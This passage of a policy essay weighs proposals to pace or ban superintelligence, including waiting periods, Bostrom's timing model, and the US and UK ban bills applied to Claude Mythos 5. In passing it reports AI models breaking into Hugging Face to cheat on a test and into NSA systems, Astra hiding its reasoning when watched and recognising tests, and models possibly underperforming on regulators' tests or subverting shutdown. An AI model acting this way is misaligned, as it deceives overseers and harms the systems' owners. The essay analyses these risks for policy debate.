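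Finally, the law would set capability thresholds. If a model passed one and the company had not made matching improvements in safety and security, the government could block the model's training or deployment. For example, a company whose model passed a threshold for skill at breaking into computer systems would need better ways of containing that model before it could continue. This measure could halt development for years, whereas a waiting period would end even if no one had learned anything.

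### What a 60- to 90-day wait would change

Suppose a company's researchers take 90 days to produce each new model when they can use the latest one immediately, but work at 80% of that speed with the previous one. If they had to wait 60 days for the latest model, they would do 48 days' worth of work in that time and finish after 102 days, 12 days late. In general, the delay is the length of the wait multiplied by the share of research speed lost. The table gives the cycle length in days for invented values of that loss.

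| Wait | Research at 80% speed during the wait | Research at 50% speed | No research on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 14 days | 93 | 97 | 104 |
| 60 days | 102 | 120 | 150 |
| 90 days | 108 | 135 | 180 |

A 90-day wait would double the length of the cycle only if researchers stopped all work on capabilities, which Amodei does not propose. If the older model were nearly as useful as the new one, the wait would make little difference.

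Real cycles may be shorter than 90 days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A 60-day wait would outlast a 45-day cycle, so researchers would always be at least one model behind. If each step back to an older model cut their speed by another fifth, the 45-day cycle would grow by 26%, to about 57 days, compared with 13% for the 90-day cycle.

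Using a more detailed model of AI progress, Lifland gives a median estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls both figures highly uncertain. He also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

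Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland thinks this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. He expects Anthropic's decision to start training its next model six weeks late to cause a delay of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

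Besides causing delay, a waiting period for new models could help safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that safety researchers at Anthropic may use a new model immediately, while their colleagues working on capabilities must wait two weeks and make do with a weaker assistant. Under a 90-day rule, safety researchers would keep that advantage for much longer. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Safety and capabilities work are hard to separate, since a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it better at research.

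### Whether a slower path ends in the same place

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would gain two to five months. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If progress depends on the number of cycles completed, lengthening a 90-day cycle to 102 or 108 days would reduce that to about 1.7 or 1.6 times the old rate, which is still faster than in early 2025. Common Dreams reported that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating", and he seems to be right about the wait.

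Strictly enforced capability thresholds could stop a company's development at a given level until it made its models safer. For models above the threshold, this would be almost the same as a ban until conditions are met, but without the public consent that the October 2025 statement demands. So the prohibitionists' claim that pacing only delays the disaster does not apply to a threshold that regulators are willing to enforce, though it does apply to the wait.

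Regulators could enforce a threshold only if they could tell whether a model was safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can do this reliably and that official approval could become "safety-washing" for dangerous work. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company that they could not say whether it was safe.

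Under Amodei's law, what happens when safety tests are inconclusive would depend on who has the burden of proof. If the government had to show that a model presented an unacceptable risk, the company could go ahead. Under a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, inconclusive tests would keep the ban in force. Both policies rely on the same measurements, and both will sometimes lead to wrong decisions. The ban would more often block safe systems, while Amodei's law would more often allow dangerous ones unless Congress put the burden of proof on companies.

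Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research, which regulators could measure without deciding whether a model was safe. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing the lead. His position is closer to Amodei's than a permanent ban would be, but he treats slowing down without China's agreement as a fallback.

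### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing safe AI was possible, "we would stop". Thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would find out if it was wrong. Nobody is likely to prove that safe AI is impossible, so a promise to stop that depended on proof might never take effect.

Weaker evidence could still justify a stop. A safety method might work on several generations of models and then fail on the next. Models might misbehave more often as they became more capable, even though more people were working on safety. Or they might become so good at recognising tests that a good result meant nothing, a problem Astra's testers have begun to see. But a company could take any of these as a reason to slow down further and try again, which is how Amodei responded to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could make his promise definite by committing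 not to start a new training run while its evaluators cannot tell a model's behaviour in tests from its ordinary behaviour.

Even then, someone would have to decide whether the company had reached the limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of voluntary safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. When METR published its report on 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that in the coming weeks the company would release its own analysis of where it stood.

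METR's investigators spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from their report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence its investigators had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. The risk of speeding up other developers is a real safety reason for secrecy, but secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Embedded evaluators might well see that Anthropic's safety methods were failing, but people outside would learn of it only if the evaluators were free to tell them.

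The promise also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, but evaluators can observe only what the company does. If its leaders lost confidence and carried on, the company would look much the same from outside as it does now. They would have a strong financial reason to carry on, because Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November. Even if Anthropic did stop, its rivals could continue. If Amodei concluded that nobody could build AI safely, he would therefore have the same reason as Miotti to want a ban that applied to everyone.

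His proposed law would require companies to disclose serious incidents, which would help if a failure was sudden and obvious. But a company's researchers might lose faith in their safety methods over months of disappointing experiments, without any incident that the company had to disclose.

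## The case that a ban is needless or harmful

Amodei wants to slow AI development because he thinks it is dangerous. Many opponents of a ban are less worried, and they disagree with one another. Some think superintelligence is too muddled an idea to write into law. Others expect it to arrive and want it soon, because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them. Still others aren't very afraid of AI but worry about the governments that would police it.

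### Whether superintelligence is a real prospect

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, replied to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He argues that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and that nobody can measure and compare it in people and machines. For example, a program may pass the bar exam largely by recalling the law and still be unfit to practise it.

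That is a good warning about test scores, but the campaigners' case doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because they are worried about AI that does better than people at most tasks. A system that wrote better software, ran better experiments and negotiated better deals than people do would be just as powerful whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

Kaplan also expects self-improvement to level off. In his example, a programmer might cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it. He is surely right that AI has limits too, but the important question is how far above human ability those limits are. The browser became 100 times faster without reaching its limit.

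Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, debated Max Tegmark in November 2025 (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Ball argued that people have long used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that neither process ran out of control. Tegmark replied that people had taken part in every such process and set its pace.

Results from 2026 show no sign of progress levelling off, and METR's study of Anthropic found that it had sped up. In August, the technology newsletter Platformer reported Anthropic's claim that an unreleased model had made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to. The claim is the company's own, and skill at mathematics may not extend to running a business or a war. But anyone who argues that current methods have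 nearly reached their limits has to explain why progress sped up.

Kaplan's most important claim is that computers have no goals except those people give them. He wrote the day after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, which he cites in support. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told its model to attempt advanced attacks. The model broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, finished its task and "dutifully reported its results". OpenAI's slowness to discover the attack makes this account harder to accept, but Kaplan may be right that the model had no goal beyond a good result.

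Kaplan calls an AI's failure to carry out its user's intentions a "bug", while Scher and colleagues call it misalignment. Their warning about deadly side effects applies even if the AI is pursuing a goal that people gave it. Kaplan's answer, that the fault would be ours if someone told an AI to wipe out humanity, assigns blame without making anyone safer.

People can doubt that superintelligence is near and still want a halt. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, opposes the Sanders–Casar bill, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives doubters the best reason to resist a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless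 and refuse another when they needed it.

### What people would lose by waiting

Kaplan hopes AI will produce vaccines against any virus and help prevent asteroid strikes and mass starvation. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and he thinks self-driving vehicles could cut those deaths by 80 to 90%. Tegmark also wants self-driving cars. He counts them and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, among the controllable tools that a ban should leave alone. Kaplan himself says that scientists at Stanford are making faster progress with "merely the current early wave of AI systems". These benefits are a reason to draft a ban narrowly, but they don't show that anyone needs superintelligence.

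Kaplan also argues that good AI is the best defence against bad AI. He says a system that finds security flaws could probably fix them in not much more time. This may work for today's hacking tools, but against a superintelligence, the defending AI would have to be about as capable as the attacker, and people would need to control that AI too.

Bostrom has a better argument, because it concerns benefits that perhaps only superintelligence could bring. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and asks when the people now alive should have it.

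In his basic model, people have 40 years left to live on average, so their yearly risk of death, m₀, is 1/40, or 2.5%. If superintelligence works, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Average life expectancy rises to 1,400 years, and the yearly risk, m₁, falls to 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If superintelligence fails, everyone dies at once. If the only choice were now or never, launching it would raise average life expectancy at any risk of failure below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, more than the 40 people have now.

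Waiting is usually better than either, because safety research can lower the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls exponentially at an annual rate r. His solution amounts to launching once it has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The formula then gives a risk of 0.0243 / 0.130, or 18.6%, which would take 9.4 years to reach. Launching at once would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, although a fifth of those now alive would die before the launch.

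If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting would lower it from 50% to 49.5%, while one person in 40 died of ordinary causes. In that case, launching immediately would be better than waiting. The starting risk matters just as much. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best waiting time in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is zero for a starting risk of 5%, eight months for 20% and 13.8 years for 80%.

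The results also depend on how much people value distant years and how much longer they would live. The starting risk is 50% throughout the table. The middle column of waits uses Bostrom's version in which each year of life counts 3% less than the one before. The last column applies his basic formula to a superintelligence that raises life expectancy to only 60 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait in the basic model | With later years discounted at 3% | With 60 years of life instead of 1,400 |
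|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | 74 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 19.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |

When safety research is slow, a fairly modest change in assumptions turns an immediate launch into a delay of decades. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would fall, so a government cannot use the model to decide how long to wait, but it can use the model to test proposals. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a ten-year delay is about right in the basic model for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. With the same rate of progress and Hinton's 10–20% risk, the best wait would be eight months at most.

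The model counts strongly against a permanent ban. In the basic version, never launching is the best choice only if the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing. A ban that ends when superintelligence is safe enough does better, provided the condition is not too strict. In the worked example, waiting until the risk had fallen to 1% would take 37 years. With that wait, people would live 572 more years on average, which is worse than launching at once with a 50% chance of killing everybody.

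Many readers will reject the model because of that last result. It counts only the interests of people alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of every future generation. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason to hurry because they have fewer years to lose, though he accepts that they may also care about their grandchildren.

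Waiting would also do less harm if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a treatment, expected within five years, that reduces age-related decline by 90%. People might then reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence, since their risk of dying in that time would be no greater than their current risk over less than ten years. If Tegmark is right about what ordinary AI tools can do for medicine, such a treatment becomes more likely and a long ban less harmful.

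Bostrom's more detailed models raise a problem for the timing of any ban. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would usually move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before deployment. MIRI would stop much earlier, before anyone had such a system. They disagree largely about whether researchers could safely contain the system while studying it. OpenAI's failure to contain much weaker agents in July is a reason to doubt that they could.

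### Who would hold the power to enforce a ban

Ball shares the worry that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially authorised group could do this work, giving it a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel". He most fears a tyranny in which a few rulers control the tools of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges and a large underclass has little power over its own life. He thinks licensing AI would make such a society more likely.

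MIRI's plan includes something close to what he describes, a global development project that the United States and China would probably control at first. A permanent ban would avoid this, because nobody would ever have permission to build superintelligence, but it would also give up more benefits than any other kind of ban. A government that wanted to keep those benefits available would have to decide who was allowed to pursue them.

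Both kinds of ban need inspectors. Bostrom worries that strong enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary ban could become permanent because research could not continue anywhere else. He suggests that the ban might become permanent without anyone intending it, because officials who were neither old nor ill would have personal reasons to put off launching superintelligence. By the time they were old, younger officials with the same reasons would have replaced them.

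Bostrom does see one advantage in an international ban over a national one. A national ban might exempt military work, so research would move into secret programmes, where it could help someone stage a coup. A worldwide ban with effective inspections and no military exemption might avoid this.

How intrusive inspections would need to be depends partly on how long the ban lasts. At first, inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centers. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed, as Scher and colleagues expect, inspectors would later have to watch much smaller ones. Bostrom considers the extreme case in which consumer hardware is enough. The danger to civil liberties is therefore a serious objection to a ban lasting generations, but a weaker one to a five-year ban.

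Supporters reply that superintelligence would concentrate power too. Tegmark told Ball that people like Sanders dread a future in which a tiny group in San Francisco controls the economy and everyone else lives on its handouts. If superintelligence obeyed its owner, that owner would probably have far more power than the inspectors enforcing a ban. Tegmark also pointed out that he is not allowed to start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be, and few people consider that tyranny. But computers have many more ordinary uses than plutonium, so policing them would affect many more people.

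### Regulating harms instead

Kaplan wants the government to set standards, have independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems, and limit what people may do with AI. Ball prefers to let rules develop from experience, with courts making companies pay for the harm they cause, industry gradually agreeing on standards, and governments eventually putting those standards into law. People are already suing AI companies over physical harm they blame on chatbots.

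Ball would act in advance against some extreme dangers, but by regulating a physical step that the harm depends on. For example, someone who designs a virus with AI still needs a laboratory to make its genetic material, so the law can require suppliers of that material to screen orders. Ball worked on such rules in the Trump administration. They would also protect against viruses designed without AI, and they would not restrict what AI companies could build.

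He distrusts any regulator that must approve AI models before release. He says he would not be concerned if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expects the justices would clear them all. But he thinks a real regulator would also hear from unions and other interest groups, and might block a safe and useful model because it threatened jobs. He adds that regulators hold on to old assumptions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, expects companies to test drugs on large groups, even though some of the best new treatments may suit only one patient.

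The main weakness of learning from experience is that a disaster may leave no survivors to learn from it. Ball admitted that a pandemic causing $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the loss unpaid. When Tegmark asked whom a company would compensate after human extinction, Ball agreed that liability would not help. But he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government.

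Events since that debate, such as the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's release of Astra without a clear safety verdict, make it harder to rely on the companies' caution. Neither case involved a threat to the government, so Ball's prediction may still hold, but a company can only hold back a model if it recognises the danger in time. Screening purchases of genetic material also would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which took place entirely on computers.

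Ball puts the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% if governments do not regulate it. If Ball is right, ordinary regulation is clearly better than a ban, but if the risk is anywhere near Tegmark's figure, it is reckless to wait for harm before acting. Neither estimate is well supported. Ball offered no calculation, and Tegmark cites a paper in which he and three students estimated that one leading method of control would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario, though another method might work better.

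Tegmark and Ball disagreed less about policy than about probabilities. Tegmark said a law would not have to define superintelligence. It would require a company to convince independent experts that it could control its system, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime and said he might accept some required safety evidence, depending on the details. But if no company could yet meet the standard for a superintelligent system, Tegmark's proposal would have the same effect as a ban until one could.

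### What better drafting could fix

Marcus calls the Sanders–Casar proposal "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI". He thinks it is too broad, would leave the United States behind other countries and underestimates how hard it is to compare AI with people. He also objects that it focuses on hypothetical dangers and neglects the harm AI does now. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that systems already in use have the traits the bill would prohibit.

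After Marcus wrote, Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition but kept the ban permanent. The Los Angeles Times reported that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could keep making narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. They could build systems with more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could align, control and oversee those systems. Marcus likes that this would give companies a reason to work on safety. The wording also fills a gap in the institute's October 2025 statement by giving the decision to an independent authority.

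A law along these lines would deal with the complaint that the ban is permanent, and it would keep most of the benefits Kaplan describes. It would do little to reassure Ball, since the authority would have the kind of power he fears. Bostrom's objection would also remain if "high assurance" meant waiting decades for the last few percentage points of safety. Officials would still have to measure a system's combined intelligence, generality and autonomy, which Kaplan doubts anyone can do.

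## Whether superintelligence can be defined well enough to prohibit

Jerry Kaplan's doubt that anyone can measure intelligence becomes more serious when a prison sentence depends on the measurement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, defines superintelligence mainly by comparing an AI system's abilities with people's. The British bill instead defines it by whether a system could defeat the state. Both bills also restrict precursors to superintelligence, and those clauses would affect AI companies much sooner than the ban itself.

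ControlAI wrote the British bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft circulating by May 2026, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, some of which may have changed before Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September.

### Better than people, or able to defeat the state

As introduced, the American bill bans any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate. It also bans any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government, even if that AI doesn't meet the first description.

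The sponsors' change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters for a model like Astra, which Greg Brockman, whose company built it, thought might qualify as AGI. The summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September covered systems that equalled people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. An AGI would have counted as superintelligence under that wording, so Astra might have been covered. The later wording would cover Astra only if it were better than people in most domains.

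The sponsors' release does not specify which people a system must outperform to count as superintelligent. Suppose a court listed ten domains, and an AI system beat the average adult in seven of them but the best specialists in only two. It would be superintelligent by the first standard but not the second. Someone would also have to decide how to count domains. Mathematics could be one domain or fifty, and a company could change the result by splitting up the subjects in which its system was weak.

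A regulator could settle much of this by publishing a list of tests and the score at which a model counts as superintelligent. Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence without comparing AI to people. Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. A judge would not need a theory of intelligence to apply this, and could hear evidence from the people who defend those institutions. The clause also covers a system that obeys its owner perfectly, which would not fit Miotti's own description of superintelligence as something "no human can control".

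Clause 3 is weak because a system could meet it without being especially intelligent. Clause 2 counts as AI any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. An adaptive computer virus that shut down police radios and army communications might therefore legally be a superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. Its status would also depend on its targets' defences, so if the police replaced a vulnerable radio network, the same virus might no longer qualify. Supporters could rightly reply that nobody should be building such a virus anyway, but Parliament has already legislated against attacks on computers in the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

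Both texts require officials to judge what a system could do to a government. Because officials cannot let the system try, they would have to infer the answer from tests of smaller abilities, such as breaking into a single network. The precursor clauses cover some of those smaller abilities directly.

### What counts as a precursor

The American bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Del Schlangen in Reason. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and it counts use inside the company that built the system as deployment. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has said that the bill would halt the capacity to develop biochemical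 weapons, and the sponsors want the new federal department to remove models' ability to subvert shutdown commands, so both abilities are probably on the list too.

A company can at least check its model against the six characteristics if they are a complete list. If they are only examples, "could lead to" might cover almost any useful ability, such as a good memory. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the sponsors have a strong reason to make the list complete.

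The bill's pause applies to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, regardless of what it can do. A model above that threshold would be paused until the department issued its rules, even if it had none of the six characteristics. The pause would not cover a smaller model that could hack, but that model would still be illegal.

ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants". Compute is a resource, and the home secretary could make suppliers record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, why, but the draft sets no maximum. The skills are hacking, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. They count only if a system can exercise them independently, with people doing little more than giving nominal approval or carrying out the system's instructions. Developers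 would have to take official precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering their training data. The draft names one accelerant, automated AI research, and bans it.

The British draft would let people keep using a system that had a precursor skill but not deliberately improve that skill, whereas the American bill would make it illegal merely to possess the system. If a skill approached a dangerous level, British ministers could still order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

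### Intent, recklessness and punishment

ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to work intentionally on developing superintelligence or on facilitating its development. Under clause 7, facilitation includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A security firm that trained an AI to break into computers on its own, to help clients find their weak points, might therefore commit the offence without wanting to build a superintelligence. Clause 7 also bars the firm from defending itself by pointing to the work's benefits or by showing that it was a sideline to other research.

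Recklessness would also be enough for a conviction. Prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider this risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Clause 8 creates a presumption of substantial risk whenever the work has a material connection with an improvement in a precursor skill. If a company made its model better at programming and the model also became better at hacking, the presumption would apply, but the company could answer that it had weighed the risk sensibly and followed the official precautions. If it had ignored the relevant precautions, the court could treat that as proof of recklessness unless the company produced evidence to the contrary.

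English criminal courts normally call people reckless only if they knew about the risk, but the draft would also cover a developer who never thought about it.

An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that means up to £1 billion, then up to about £1.4 million a day. The court would also confiscate the model and normally order its destruction. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties. A developer who only neglected the precautions would face a fine. Clause 20, which sets that fine, refers to the wrong subsection, but Parliament could easily correct the error.

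Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that under the American bill, certain company decision-makers and individuals outside the companies could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly breaking the law. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property or face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

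Published accounts of the American bill mention no presumption of risk like the British one, and prosecutors would need it less. They would have to prove that a system had a listed characteristic, but not that it might lead to superintelligence. This could be hard on a careful company, because if it tested its new model and found that the model could hack, it would already possess an illegal system. ControlAI's draft deals with such accidents by requiring ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme for developers who took the right precautions.

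### Claude Mythos 5 under both texts

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a useful test case because people have described what the Mythos models can do in both hacking and AI research. According to General Rudd, a Mythos model broke into the National Security Agency's classified systems. That model may have been an earlier version, but Mythos 5 is unlikely to be much worse at hacking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low.

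The table assumes that the relevant work took place in the country whose law applies.

| Clause | Would Mythos 5 meet it? |
|---|---|
| US: exceeds people across most domains | Probably not, unless the comparison is with an average adult |
| US: could destroy or disempower humanity | No good evidence that it could |
| US: can hack into computers | Yes |
| US: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably |
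| US: trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly, since the largest runs now exceed this |
| UK draft: could seriously damage security by circumventing the authorities | Arguably |
| UK draft: has a precursor skill | Probably, in hacking |
| UK draft: carries out automated AI research | Probably not, while people approve each stage |

The British definition of superintelligence was supposed to describe something far beyond today's models, but the word "circumvent" may make it broad enough to cover Mythos 5. An AI that can break into an intelligence agency's classified systems can arguably circumvent the agency and do serious damage to national security. If a court agreed, anyone who intentionally operated Mythos 5 in Britain could face life imprisonment under clause 9.

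ControlAI presumably does not intend this, since its campaign describes superintelligence as something still to come. A defence lawyer could argue that breaking into an agency's computers is different from preventing the agency from doing its job, but changing the text would be safer. Clause 3 does not require a system to act independently, so it covers a powerful tool used by a human spy. Adding the independence test that the draft already applies to precursor skills would exclude many such tools.

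The British draft would apply to companies that do a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work in the United Kingdom. It might therefore cover a company that trained its models abroad but managed the project from London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The American clause on AI research is the hardest to apply to Mythos 5, although the evidence on it is the most detailed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent progress on well-defined tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and found that the pace had nearly doubled. The investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

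If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI's contribution the pace would be 1.18, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. But the result depends on how the investigators analyse the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that their estimates of the total acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. The table illustrates this by applying the same 80% share to each estimate.

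| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old | Part of the speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 times | 1.08 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's own index | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Highest result | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

A judge would probably say that a system "greatly" accelerated research if it doubled the speed, but not if it added 8%. A judge could decide either way on a factor of 1.6. These figures may also be too low for applying the bill, because its definition depends on what a system can do, not on how much it has added since a certain date, and Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025.

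Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reported that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and a company does not progress 12 times as fast just because its employees finish their own tasks 12 times as fast.

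Anthropic's more careful estimates are close to METR's. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic's later documents for individual models gave at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

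Congress would not gain much by replacing "greatly" with a number. If the limit had been a factor of two, Anthropic could have argued in August that its speed-up was 1.97, and the outcome would have depended on the choice of statistical method. METR's investigators had data that outsiders don't normally see and interviewed about 15 employees, yet their estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. They also warn that their main measure may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove a particular speed-up beyond reasonable doubt.

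The word "automate" may be easier to apply. Schlangen points out that a system that automates research falls under the clause however much it speeds up the research. METR found that Anthropic's staff still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Mythos 5 therefore automates some steps in AI research but not the whole process. Unless the bill specifies how much of the process a system must automate, a company cannot know whether it is complying.

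### Whether the American bill outlaws present systems

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would prohibit AI that companies already use, and he cites the sponsors' own words. In their September release, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of precursors. The break-ins of 2026 leave little doubt that Schlangen is right about hacking. He is probably right about research too, but that depends on what "automate" and "greatly" mean.

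One reply is that the sponsors mean to outlaw these systems. Casar said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. This makes sense if superintelligence could follow soon after such a capability appears, because the law then has to apply to precursors of superintelligence, which may already exist.

Given the reply, the result is probably not a drafting mistake, but it makes the bill's title misleading. People who told pollsters in October 2025 that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was safe were not asking for a ban on present models. The bill's temporary pause would also not end for every model. Once the new department had issued its rules, a company could apply for approval of a large model, but a model with a listed characteristic would still be illegal.

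The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company could presumably keep its model if it removed the dangerous capability. That may be very difficult, because repairing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, and a model that is good at programming is useful for AI research even if no one trained it for that. ControlAI's draft allows for this overlap by requiring developers to identify and manage, but not eliminate, skills that might make a model better at hacking or another precursor skill.

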